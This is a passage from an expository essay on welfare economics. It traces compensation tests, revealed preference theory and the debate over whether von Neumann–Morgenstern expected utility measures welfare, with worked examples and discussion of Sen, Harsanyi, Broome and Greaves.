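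The test also has a logical flaw, which Tibor Scitovsky discovered in 1941. Suppose that in situation X Adam has two loaves and Eve has one pint of milk, while in Y Adam has one loaf and Eve has two pints. Each would most like one loaf and one pint. If they move from X to Y, Eve could give Adam a pint. He would then have his favourite bundle, and she would have one pint, as she did in X. So Y passes the test against X. If they move back, Adam could give Eve a loaf. She would then have her favourite bundle, and he would have one loaf, as he did in Y. So X passes against Y too. Two situations cannot each be better than the other, so a situation can pass the test without being better. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and its reversal fails.

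To apply the test, economists measure gains and losses in money, based on what people would be willing to pay. Suppose the price of bread falls from $3 to 75 cents. Maria, with her $12, now buys eight loaves and six pints, for a product of 48. If she had only $6 at the new prices, she would buy four loaves and three pints, which would put her back on her old indifference curve, with a product of 12. So she would pay at most $6 for the price cut. At the old prices, she would need $24 to do as well as she does with the price cut, buying four loaves and twelve pints, again for a product of 48. So she would want another $12 to give up the price cut.

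Economists call the $6 the compensating variation and the $12 the equivalent variation. Hicks developed both ideas in the early 1940s, building on Marshall's account of how much more people would pay for a good than they do pay. Each amount is the same for every utility function that represents Maria's preferences, so using them does not require cardinal utility. Because the amounts are in dollars, an economist can add them to other people's.

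The same price cut for Maria is worth $6 on the first measure and $12 on the second, although both sums look like amounts of benefit. Feldman notes that both measures are positive when a person prefers the change, negative when she prefers things as they were, and zero when she is indifferent. The amounts also depend on how much money people have. Rosa, with $36, would pay up to $18 for the same price cut. If an agency could cut the price for only one of them and went by willingness to pay, it would choose Rosa, even though she has the same tastes as Maria and already eats three times as much bread.

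Davis reports that most welfare theorists eventually gave up compensation tests as unworkable, though the tests kept a role in cost-benefit analysis. Some defenders of cost-benefit analysis treat willingness to pay as evidence of welfare, which requires a separate argument about when people are good judges of their own interests.

### Did the ordinalists answer the old question?

On the usual account, the ordinalists made economics more scientific by getting rid of a quantity nobody could measure. Cooter and Rappoport, in *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?* (1984), argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists asked rather than making progress on the old ones. Davis explains that Cooter and Rappoport had in mind a school of "material welfare" economists, who defined economics differently from the ordinalists and accepted a wider range of evidence.

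Ackerman (2022), drawing on their article, contrasts the basic needs that people share with the unpredictable variety of individual desires that the ordinalists emphasised. The contrast matters for redistribution because someone who asks how well basic needs are met can say, without a unit of pleasure, that a loaf does more for a starving family than for a well-fed one, and can cite the families' health as evidence. Explaining demand doesn't require such comparisons, and Hicks and Allen gave a better explanation of it. Their work shows that evidence from purchases cannot support Pigou's argument, but it leaves open whether other evidence could.

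The economist I. M. D. Little replied in 1985. He had long held that one can recognise a value judgement by its emotive language, which influences people's attitudes as well as describing facts. Cooter and Rappoport answered that words have this force only within a framework of ideas, and that every framework persuades by selecting what to study. They concluded that the older welfare economics was neither more nor less normative than its successor. Still, Little's view fits the history of "better off" rather well. If Hicks had written "on a higher indifference curve" throughout his article on welfare, fewer readers would have taken his results as reasons for a policy. Hennipman's *A New Look at the Ordinalist Revolution* (1988) also commented on Cooter and Rappoport's article, and Rappoport replied in the same issue.

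Davis agrees that the research agenda changed, but he thinks the deeper cause was a new view of ethics, the emotive theory, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer made popular. According to this theory, moral judgements express feelings and are neither true nor false. Economists who accepted it would naturally want to keep such judgements out of their science. This explanation is hard to apply to Robbins, because Ayer's book appeared in 1936, after both editions of Robbins's *Essay*. Kawamata, in *The Rise and Fall of Ordinalism*, traces Robbins's position to the sociologist Max Weber, who separated the study of facts from judgements of value without relying on Ayer's theory.

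Davis's main criticism of Cooter and Rappoport, which does not depend on this history, is that if every theory is normative because it selects what to study, we learn almost nothing about a theory from calling it normative. He distinguishes controversial assumptions, such as that people always want more, from claims about what is right, fair or good for people. His example of such a claim in ordinalist economics is that a person is better off in one situation than in another if and only if she prefers the first. An economist can accept everything Hicks and Allen proved about demand and still reject that claim.

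## Revealed preference from 1938: inferring utility from choice

Hicks and Allen removed amounts of utility from the theory of demand, but their theory still started from a person's ranking of bundles, which nobody can observe. Paul Samuelson thought that their criticism of earlier economists applied to them as well. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he pointed out that if we can't learn by introspection how a person's utility behaves, many people will deny that we can learn the shape of her indifference curves that way. For example, the theory assumes that a shopper will give up less and less milk for each extra loaf of bread. If the only reason to believe this is that it leads to plausible predictions about what she buys, it can't also explain why she buys it.

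Samuelson proposed to start from purchases and drop what he called "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". His central assumption, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a shopper buys one bundle when she could have afforded a second, she never buys the second when she can afford the first. The axiom involves only prices and purchases, so an economist can check it against receipts.

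### Testing the receipts

Suppose Nora spends her money on oranges and pots of soup. In the first week she buys four oranges and one pot. In the second week soup is more expensive, and she buys two oranges and two pots.

| | Orange | Pot of soup | Cost of 4 oranges, 1 pot | Cost of 2 oranges, 2 pots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | $6 (bought) | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $3 | $7 | $8 (bought) |

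In week 1, she chose the first bundle when the second cost the same. In week 2, she chose the second, although the first was a dollar cheaper. These choices together violate the weak axiom.

Indifference between the two bundles would explain her choice in week 1, when they cost the same, but not her choice in week 2 if she always prefers having more. In week 2 she could have bought five oranges and one pot for her $8, but she chose two oranges and two pots. So she ranks two oranges and two pots at least as high as five oranges and one pot, and therefore higher than four oranges and one pot. But in week 1 she ranked four oranges and one pot at least as high as two oranges and two pots, so no single ranking is consistent with both choices.

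The test depends on the assumption that Nora prefers more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without some such assumption every set of purchases passes, because a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. The test therefore checks jointly whether Nora has a stable ranking and whether she prefers more to less.

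The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, and a shopper can satisfy it without having a preference ordering. Suppose a man has $4 a day to spend, and each day he buys two different items from a choice of bread, cheese and an apple.

| | Bread | Cheese | Apple | Bread and apple | Bread and cheese | Cheese and apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 (bought) | $3 | $5 |
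| Tuesday | $3 | $1 | $2 | $5 | $4 (bought) | $3 |
| Wednesday | $2 | $3 | $1 | $3 | $5 | $4 (bought) |

On Monday a shopper buys bread and an apple when he could have afforded bread and cheese. On Tuesday he buys bread and cheese over cheese and an apple, and on Wednesday he buys cheese and an apple over bread and an apple. No two of these choices contradict each other, because each day the third bundle is too expensive. But together the three choices form a cycle, so no utility function can assign the bundle he bought a higher utility than the one he rejected on all three days.

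In 1950 the Dutch-born economist Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with the strong axiom, which forbids circles of any length. He showed that a person whose demand satisfies it behaves like someone maximising a utility function. The ordinalists' theory and the theory built on choice therefore had the same implications for demand.

Houthakker's result concerned a complete demand function, which gives a person's purchases at every combination of prices and income, but real records are finite. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem for finite records, and Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, describes it as the culmination of the work that Samuelson began. A bundle is *revealed preferred* to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more, and *strictly* revealed preferred if the other cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules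 out any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. By Afriat's theorem, a record satisfies this axiom if and only if there is a continuous utility function that always gives more goods a higher number and for which every purchase has the highest utility the person could afford.

One direction is easy. If such a function exists, utility can't rise as we go along the chain, and yet the last bundle must have more utility than the first, which is impossible. For the other direction, Afriat's method builds the function out of the receipts. It looks for a number u for each purchase and a positive number λ, the rate at which an extra dollar would add utility at that purchase, such that for any two purchases s and t

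uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices).

The conditions have no solution for Nora's original purchases. But suppose she had bought five oranges and one pot in week 2, again for $8. At week 1 prices that bundle costs $7, a dollar more than she spent in week 1, so the two purchases no longer conflict. If we assign 7 to the first purchase and 8 to the second, and set both rates at 1, the two conditions become 8 ≤ 7 + 1 and 7 ≤ 8 − 1, and both hold.

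To find the utility of any other bundle, we work out the right-hand side for it at each week's prices and take the lower result. Nora's utility is then 1 for each orange, 3 for the first pot of soup and 2 for each further pot. The most she can get is 7 with $6 in week 1 and 8 with $8 in week 2, and her choices gave her these amounts.

Nora need not have thought in these numbers, and others fit her purchases too. For example, we could count 1 for each orange, 3.5 for the first pot and 1.5 for each further pot. The two functions rank some bundles differently. Under the first, Nora is indifferent between four oranges with one pot and two oranges with two pots, since both come to 7, but under the second she prefers the four oranges with one pot, by 7.5 to 7. More purchases at other prices would narrow the possibilities. Ten years after his first article, Samuelson reported a proof by I. M. D.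 Little that an economist could trace the equivalent of an indifference curve for two goods from purchases alone, given enough well-chosen prices.

In that later article Samuelson wrote that the shopper, whom he called a "guinea-pig", reveals his preference pattern, if he has a consistent one, by his behaviour in the market. This sounds as if the preferences existed before the purchases. Guala, in *Preferences*, points out that the phrase "revealed preference" does not occur in the 1938 article. He distinguishes a radical reading of the theory, in which preferences *are* patterns of choice, from a moderate one, in which choices are evidence of preferences. The radical reading of Samuelson was once the usual one. More recently, Philippe Mongin has argued that Samuelson never meant to replace ordinal utility, and Ivan Moscati has argued that he was never a committed behaviourist.

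### Shopping for a neighbour

According to Econlib's biographical article *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left her better off. Nora's consistent purchases illustrate this. In week 2 she could have bought her old bundle for $7, but she spent $8 on a different one. So she prefers her week 2 bundle, and she was better off in Hicks's technical sense.

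Now suppose that Nora bought the oranges and soup for a sick neighbour and ate none herself. The prices and receipts are the same, so her purchases pass the same test and the same utility function represents them. But the economist can no longer conclude that Nora's own life went better in week 2. At most he has learned that she preferred what she could give her neighbour that week. She also spent $2 more that week, and may have spent less on her own lunches as a result.

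We can't simply transfer the conclusion to the neighbour either. Nora may think oranges are good for an upset stomach when they make it worse. Her purchases would be just as consistent, because the test compares her choices with one another, not with their effects on anyone.

Failing the test isn't a reliable sign of harm either. Nora's original purchases violated the weak axiom, but perhaps she was shopping for herself in week 1 and for her neighbour in week 2. If Nora loves oranges and her neighbour needs soup, each week's purchase may have been the best one for the person who ate it. An economist could restore consistency by analysing the two weeks separately, but he would have to know who the food was for, which the receipts don't record.

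### Can we even infer preferences?

So far I've accepted the preferences that the economist attributes to Nora and asked what follows about her welfare. Some critics think he isn't justified even in attributing those preferences to her.

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Amartya Sen (1973) tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that's the one he got. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he preferred it. Sen concludes that people's choices can reflect a rule of conduct as well as their preferences.

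A defender of revealed preference might answer that politeness helps shape the boy's preferences, since preferences in economic theory reflect everything that bears on choice. He really would then prefer to take the small apple. But more precisely, he prefers leaving the large apple for his friend to grabbing it himself, and it doesn't follow that he likes being left with the small one. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point in *Objects of revealed preference* about someone who takes an apple so that another person can have the banana. An economist who records only that she chose an apple over a banana will probably predict the wrong choice when she is alone with the fruit bowl.

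Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people care only about the goods in their own bundles. This makes the test usable, but it excludes shoppers like Nora. Economists could instead include everything she might care about in the description of an option, but then, as Schwarz says, the same option never comes up twice. Four oranges and a pot of soup for a neighbour with a fever is a different option from the same food for a neighbour who is getting better. No purchase can then contradict another, so any behaviour passes the weak axiom.

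Another objection is that people have preferences between outcomes they don't get to choose between. Suppose Ann is deciding whether to lend Ben her car, and Ben will then decide whether to fill the tank before he returns it. Whether Ann should lend it depends partly on how much she minds getting it back empty. But she never chooses between a full tank and an empty one, so if preferences are just choices, she has no preference between the two. Hausman argues that game theory would then be impossible, since it has to assign each player a utility for outcomes that depend on what other players do. Similarly, voters prefer one winner to another, although no single voter chooses the winner.

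### The two diners

Guala's main example is about belief. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to the other pizzeria, Pizza Vesuvio, and believes that both are open. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes that it is closed tonight. In Hausman's retelling, Pizza Vesuvio is actually open. If we infer the men's preferences from where they eat and which restaurants are open, we will wrongly conclude that Tony also prefers Pizza Bella Napoli.

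The mistake also matters for prediction. In another of Guala's cases, neither Tony nor Vincent gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but thinks that nobody else will contribute, while Vincent hates Christmas fairs. If the organiser announced that half the street had already paid, Tony might contribute but Vincent would not.

We could solve this problem by finding out what Tony believes, and we can often infer beliefs from behaviour if we know what a person wants. If we knew that Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, his walking past it would suggest that he thinks it is closed. But we can't use that inference here, because his preference is what we are trying to discover. Guala calls this a circle from which the behaviourist has no satisfactory way out. An economist who isn't a behaviourist can just ask Tony, and Sen thought that economists had exaggerated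 the difficulty of learning about preferences from what people tell them.

The economist Koen Decancq, in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, accepts the argument in principle but doubts that the problem comes up much in economists' daily work. Hausman's 2012 book illustrates the problem with Romeo, who chooses death because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could have eloped with her. Decancq observes that most empirical studies deal with situations where people's beliefs stay fixed. This seems fair for a weekly shop, where Nora can see what the soup costs and knows what it tastes like. It is less reassuring for choices of pensions, insurance or medical treatment, where people often misunderstand what they are choosing.

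### Thoma's defence and Hausman's reply

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but thinks they need it only to describe the options. Tony believed that Pizza Vesuvio was closed, so we should leave it off his list of options. We then describe him as choosing Pizza Bella Napoli over, say, cooking at home, and draw no conclusion about which pizzeria he prefers. In Thoma's view, the description of the options should fit the person's own beliefs about them and include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change their choice.

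Once the options are described correctly, Thoma wants to keep psychology out of the definition of preference. For her, saying that someone prefers one option to another means only that they do or would choose it from some specified set, whatever goes on in their head. Economists then don't have to settle how people make decisions, and they can apply one theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

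*Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* argues against the view that decision theory explains choices by everyday mental states. Thoma says most philosophers in the field hold this view. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to distinguish coffee before a meeting from coffee on a quiet day. But it isn't plausible that she consults such a ranking on the quiet morning, when she just feels like coffee.

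Hausman replied in 2024 that if we describe options as each diner sees them, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chooses Pizza Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio, and Tony chooses it believing he couldn't. An observer who sees both men walk into the same restaurant can't tell these choices apart, so the theory loses the advantage of starting from something observable. Hausman agrees that nobody has a ranking in her head as finely divided as the coffee example requires, but he thinks Thoma's version has the same problem. A person's choices are as coarse as her tastes, and an economist who has watched her drink coffee on many quiet days still won't predict that she'll ask for tea when she has a sore throat.

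His other main argument is about the words "or would choose", which Thoma needs because people have preferences between things they have never had to choose between. Hausman has never chosen between bran flakes and toast with marmalade, and this doesn't show which he prefers. But a hypothetical choice isn't behaviour. Saying that he would choose the toast means that he is now disposed to choose it if he comes to believe that he has the choice. Hausman argues that a disposition that depends on belief in this way is already a mental state, and it is what he means by a preference.

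He does concede one point to Guala, that committees, animals and robots can also have dispositions to choose that depend on how they represent their options. A view of preferences as human mental states is therefore less general than Thoma's.

Schwarz thinks neither of them has solved the problem. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you pick up the petrol. The options you believe you have seem to be taking the water and taking the petrol, but it would be absurd to conclude that you prefer petrol. Or suppose you suspect that the apple in the bowl is made of wax. Whether you take it depends on how strongly you suspect this and how much you would mind. A list of the options you believe you have or lack is too crude to capture that. The usual remedy is to treat the apple as a gamble, but then the economist needs to know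 what probabilities you assign as well as what you choose.

Other critics complain that revealed preference theory can't explain anything. If preferring the apple just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Kaitlyn Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this complaint relies on the wrong view of explanation, and that we can explain facts by showing how they fit into a wider pattern. Her answer is fairly convincing for Nora, because a utility function that fits fifty of her purchases helps us predict the fifty-first. It is less convincing for Tony, whose pattern of eating out will change as soon as he learns that Pizza Vesuvio is open.

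Much of this dispute is about what to call a preference. Thoma and Hausman disagree less than they seem to about what an economist can infer. Both agree that knowing where Tony ate isn't enough to tell which pizzeria he prefers, and that one would also need to know what he believed.

### Two inferences and two premises

Consider an economist who reasons like this:

1. Vincent chose Pizza Bella Napoli over Pizza Vesuvio.
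2. So he prefers Pizza Bella Napoli.
3. So eating there was better for him.

To get from line 1 to line 2, the economist has to assume that Vincent saw his options as line 1 describes them, and that his choice expressed his ranking of those options. In Guala's story, this is true of Vincent and false of Tony. Evidence about belief can support the assumption. For example, we could ask Vincent whether he knew both places were open, or see whether he makes the same choice with both menus in front of him.

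None of this evidence supports the step from line 2 to line 3. Suppose Vincent knows exactly what both restaurants offer and enjoys the food at Pizza Vesuvio more, but chooses Pizza Bella Napoli because his cousin has just opened it and needs customers. His choice reveals his preference perfectly, but he may have had a worse evening than he would have had at Pizza Vesuvio. To reach line 3, the economist needs a separate premise, for example that Vincent was thinking only of his own good and judged it correctly. Some economists, such as Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, avoid the step by defining welfare in terms of choice, but then line 3 no longer means that the evening was good for Vincent.

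The two premises can fail independently. Tony was thinking only of his own dinner and is an excellent judge of pizza, so his preferences are a good guide to what is better for him. The economist still goes wrong at line 2, because Tony preferred the restaurant he didn't go to.

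## Expected utility from 1944: does it measure amounts of good?

Tony preferred Pizza Vesuvio, and since he is an excellent judge of his own dinners, he would have been better off there. But we still don't know by how much. The ordinalists had shown that we can't learn this from choices between sure things, because any numbers in the right order represent those choices equally well. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that we can learn more from choices between gambles. Their work gave economists a cardinal scale of utility, which many took to be a scale of welfare.

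That step needs its own defence, even if people always prefer what is better for them. To keep the two questions apart, assume for now that they do. (The woman who nurses her neighbour is an exception. No choice of scale could turn her utility into her welfare, because her preferences put the options in a different order.)

### A scale built from gambles

Suppose Jill prefers a banana to an apple and an apple to a lemon. We give the banana a utility of 1 and the lemon a utility of 0. We then offer her either an apple for certain or a gamble that yields a banana with some probability and otherwise a lemon. If the banana is very unlikely, she will take the apple, and if it is almost certain, she will gamble. At some probability in between, she is indifferent. If that probability is 70%, the apple's utility is 0.7. If she is indifferent between a pear and the same gamble with a 50% chance of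 a banana, the pear's utility is 0.5.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a similar example to explain why such a scale also works for other gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Jill gets an apple or a pear. She is indifferent between the apple and a 70% chance of a banana, and between the pear and a 50% chance of a banana. So she is also indifferent between the coin toss and a 60% chance of a banana, which gives the coin toss a utility of 0.6, the average of 0.7 and 0.5. In general, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Broome's term for representational utility with this property is *expectational utility*.

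Jill's preferences have to satisfy certain axioms for this to work. Her ranking of gambles must be complete and transitive, and it must satisfy two further conditions:

- *Continuity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B in her ranking, and some other gamble between A and C is worse. Jill would violate this if she refused to accept any risk of a lemon, however small, for a chance to swap her apple for a banana.
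- *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when she would otherwise get the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero. This is what allows us to replace the apple in the coin toss with a gamble that she likes equally well.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy axioms of this kind, an expectational utility function represents them. Jill doesn't have to calculate anything. (An earlier version of the theory by Frank Ramsey, which appeared in 1931 after his death, had attracted little attention.)

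They also showed that Jill's preferences determine everything about the scale except its zero and its unit. We could have given the lemon 32 and the banana 212. The apple would then get 158, since it must still lie 70% of the way up. This is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If u is one expectational utility function for Jill, every other has the form au + b, where a is a positive constant and b is any constant. On all of them, the step from lemon to apple is 7/3 times as large as the step from apple to banana.

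Squaring the numbers would keep the fruit in the right order, but the apple's utility would fall to 0.49. A 70% chance of a banana would still have an average utility of 0.7, so we would wrongly predict that Jill prefers the gamble to the apple. Expectational utility is therefore cardinal, whereas the functions that represented Maria's preferences for bread and milk were only ordinal.

### Caution about money and caution about welfare

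Daniel Bernoulli used a form of expected utility theory in 1738 to show that someone can reasonably prefer $100 to an even chance of $200 or nothing, because the first $100 may do her more good than the second. But he assumed that she should be neutral about risks to the good itself, which he called *emolumentum* in Latin. The 1954 English translation translates this as "utility", though Broome thinks "good" or "benefit" would be more accurate.

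Broome gives the name *Bernoulli's hypothesis* to the assumption that expectational utility measures welfare cardinally. If w is a person's welfare, the hypothesis is that

u = aw + b, with a positive.

If utility measures amounts of welfare, a gamble with higher average utility always has higher average welfare. Since a person's preferences follow average utility by definition, only average welfare can matter to her when she compares gambles. One unit of welfare for certain must then be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two units or none.

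Broome finds Bernoulli's hypothesis implausible. Suppose the goodness of a day for him is the number of hours he spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. On the hypothesis, an hour for certain is no better than a gamble that gives him two hours or none. But the certain hour may well be better, because it avoids the risk. According to Broome, expected utility theory fell into disrepute in the early twentieth century because economists thought it required this hypothesis. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof does not require it, although they didn't make this clear.

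To see why the hypothesis matters, suppose we can measure Dora's welfare and her expectational utility is the square root of her welfare. She can have a life at level 49 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of a life at 0 and a life at 100.

| | Average welfare | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 49 for certain | 49 | 7 |
| Even gamble on 0 and 100 | 50 | 5 |

She takes the certain 49, giving up one unit of expected welfare to avoid the risk. She would take any certain level above 25. Her preferences satisfy all the axioms, so caution about welfare is compatible with expected utility theory.

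Now suppose that Dora's welfare is at level 0 and Eli's is at 49, and that Eli's utility, like Dora's, is the square root of his welfare. A health service can afford to treat only one of them.

| | Gain in welfare | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Raise Dora from 0 to 49 | 49 | 7 |
| Raise Eli from 49 to 100 | 51 | 3 |

If the health service maximises total welfare, it will treat Eli. If it maximises total utility, it will treat Dora.

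Someone who accepts Bernoulli's hypothesis would reject my description of this case and say that the real welfare levels are 0, 7 and 10. On this view, Dora turns down the gamble because rising from the middle level to the top would benefit her less than falling to the bottom would harm her. Her choices fit this description just as well. No further choices between gambles could show which description is right, because they would only confirm the utilities.

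### Arrow's warning and Harsanyi's answer

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed this out in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. Arrow wrote that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and say that a person maximises the expected value of the square root of her utility. Dora's utilities of 0, 7 and 10 would then become 0, 49 and 100. The original scale lets us state the laws of rational behaviour more conveniently, but Arrow thought it had no special ethical significance. If we gave it such significance, he warned, the distribution of income would be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling".

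Suppose Finn is neutral about risks to his welfare, while Dora is as cautious as before. We set each person's utility at 0 when their welfare is 0 and at 1 when it is 100. At a welfare of 49, Dora's utility is 0.7 and Finn's is 0.49. If both are at 0 and we can raise one of them to 49, total utility is higher if we choose Dora. If both are at 49 and we can raise one of them to 100, it is higher if we choose Finn, who would gain 0.51 to Dora's 0.3. Yet in each case Dora and Finn would gain the same amount of welfare, and they differ only in how they feel about risk.

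John Harsanyi, an economist who wanted to put utilitarianism on a new foundation, disagreed with Arrow. In 1975 he argued that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function is more than a record of a person's attitude to risk because, "as its name shows, it is a utility function". He thought its main purpose was to show how much subjective importance she attaches to her goals. Elsewhere he compared the utility he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat, and by utility he plainly meant how much each of them would benefit.

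Broome replies that the name "utility" doesn't show this, because the word doesn't mean subjective importance in ordinary English or in economists' definition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is defined by a person's preferences between gambles, so it does express her attitude to risk. Broome finds the same assumption in a 2009 article by the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who use "utility" for how well a person's life is going and also take it to be expectational.

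Harsanyi's idea doesn't have to depend on the word. Dora may refuse the gamble because the step from 0 to 49 matters more to her than the step from 49 to 100. That would be a natural explanation, but she may also refuse it because she dislikes exposing her welfare to risk.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had a better argument available, based on a theorem he proved in 1955. Gambles can be ranked by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall. Suppose the ranking for each person and the overall ranking all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that two gambles are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone, and that one is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Then we can choose an expectational utility function for each person so that one gamble is better overall than another exactly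 when the sum of people's utilities is higher.

Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of individual and social preferences. The version above follows Broome, who replaces these with what is better for each person and what is better overall. This avoids the problem of the woman nursing her neighbour, because her utility now represents what is better for her, whatever she prefers. Her utility therefore ranks her options by how good they are for her, and the only remaining dispute is whether it also measures how much better one option is than another.

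The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that probabilities are objective and known to everyone. As Broome (1990) explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, later proofs begin by allowing people's probabilities to differ, but show that the other assumptions can't all hold unless everyone's probabilities are the same. If people disagree about how likely a flood is, for example, a ranking of flood defences based on their preferences will generally have to violate one of the conditions.

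Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism. Amartya Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that utilitarians add up welfare, while the theorem concerns sums of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Treating Dora leaves both patients with a welfare of 49, and treating Eli leaves them with 0 and 100. Treating Dora gives the higher total utility (14 versus 10), but treating Eli gives the higher total welfare (100 versus 98).

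Adding up the square roots of people's welfare is a form of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more if they go to people who are worse off. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes the two views as

utilitarianism: G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …

prioritarianism: G = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) + …

G is the goodness of a state of affairs for people, each g is one person's welfare, and f rises ever more slowly as welfare increases. The theorem is compatible with both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, but it ties each to an attitude to risk. It leads to utilitarianism if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, and to prioritarianism if caution about welfare is correct, as in Dora's case. The square roots that make a certain 49 better than a gamble on 0 and 100 also make two lives at 49 better than one at 0 and one at 100.

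Harsanyi seems not to have understood Sen's objection. Greaves quotes their exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Sen called the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers "V-values" and said that we have no obligation to talk about them whenever we talk about welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would then act as a good utilitarian but disguise it with his choice of words, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined being asked what his own welfare numbers stood for, if not V-values, and answered that they reflected his views about people's welfare, which he had reached by introspection.

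The second gap is that each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, and the theorem establishes only that adding up utilities gives the right ranking for some choice of units. If we multiplied Eli's utilities by four, his gain would be 12 and outweigh Dora's 7. So even if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the theorem supports only a weighted form of utilitarianism, in which some people's welfare may count for more. Greaves accepts this criticism.

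Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close the gap with a principle of impartiality, according to which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. With the theorem, this implies that everyone's utility depends on welfare in the same way. The same attitude to risk must then be correct for everyone, so Dora and Finn can't both be right about which gambles are better for them. This partly answers Arrow, since people's actual tastes for gambling no longer affect the distribution. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that if one attitude has to be correct for everyone, neutrality stands out because it is symmetrical. That seems a weak reason, because a moderate degree of caution could also be correct for everyone.

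### Broome's better defence

Broome first asks what it means for one amount of welfare to be greater than another. A plausible answer is that the greater amount counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Compared with getting 49 for certain, Dora's gamble offers equal chances of a rise to 100 and a fall to 0. If getting 49 for certain is better for her, the possible fall counts for more than the possible rise. So we might conclude that the fall is the larger change in her welfare, as the utilities 0, 7 and 10 imply.

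This argument is weak by itself. The gamble may be worse for Dora because risk to her welfare is itself bad, even if the possible rise is slightly larger than the possible fall.

Harsanyi's theorem strengthens the case that utility measures amounts of welfare by considering how we weigh one person's gain against another's. When the health service chooses between Dora and Eli, it knows what each treatment will do, so neither patient faces any risk. Yet if the theorem's assumptions hold, Dora's gain still outweighs Eli's by 7 to 3. Utility therefore determines how much a change counts both in weighing one person's chances and in weighing different people's gains. Broome thinks this makes it much more plausible that utility measures amounts of welfare.

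The argument doesn't settle the question, though, and Broome says we don't have to accept its conclusion. A prioritarian can say that Dora's gain is smaller than Eli's but matters more because Dora is worse off. The prioritarian then has to explain what makes Dora's gain smaller. Her gain counts for more than Eli's, so the prioritarian can't measure gains by how much they count and needs another way to measure welfare.

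One can also resist the argument by rejecting one of the theorem's assumptions. Choosing between Dora and Eli raises a question of fairness, while a gamble that affects only Dora does not, so it is surprising that the same numbers should apply to both. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying expected utility theory to overall goodness. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine. Tossing a coin seems better than just giving the dose to one of them. But the two outcomes are equally good, and the axioms imply that a gamble between equally good outcomes is no better than either. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz instead rejects the assumption that links overall goodness to what is good for each person. If either Diamond or Rabinowicz is right, the theorem no longer supports Broome's defence.

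### Greaves on what "welfare" meant

Sen assumed that welfare comes in definite amounts and asked why those amounts should match von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves doubts that people who talked about welfare before decision theory had any definite amounts in mind.

Her analogy is a delivery of cubic boxes. Everyone can agree which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the length, twice the face area or twice the volume. A box with 10-inch edges is more than twice as big as one with 7-inch edges by face area, at 100 square inches to 49, but not by length. The ordinary use of "big" doesn't determine which answer is correct. Greaves thinks "welfare" was probably like this. People agreed well enough about which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't determine whether Dora's three possible lives were at 0, 49 and 100 or at 0, 7 and 10.

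If so, Sen was asking Harsanyi to show that utility matches something no one had specified. Greaves says that Harsanyi should have answered by stipulating that differences in welfare are differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This makes an unclear word more precise, much as a physicist might decide after Einstein that "mass" means rest mass. Utilitarianism, at least in its weighted form, then becomes a definite claim, and the theorem shows that it is true if the assumptions are.

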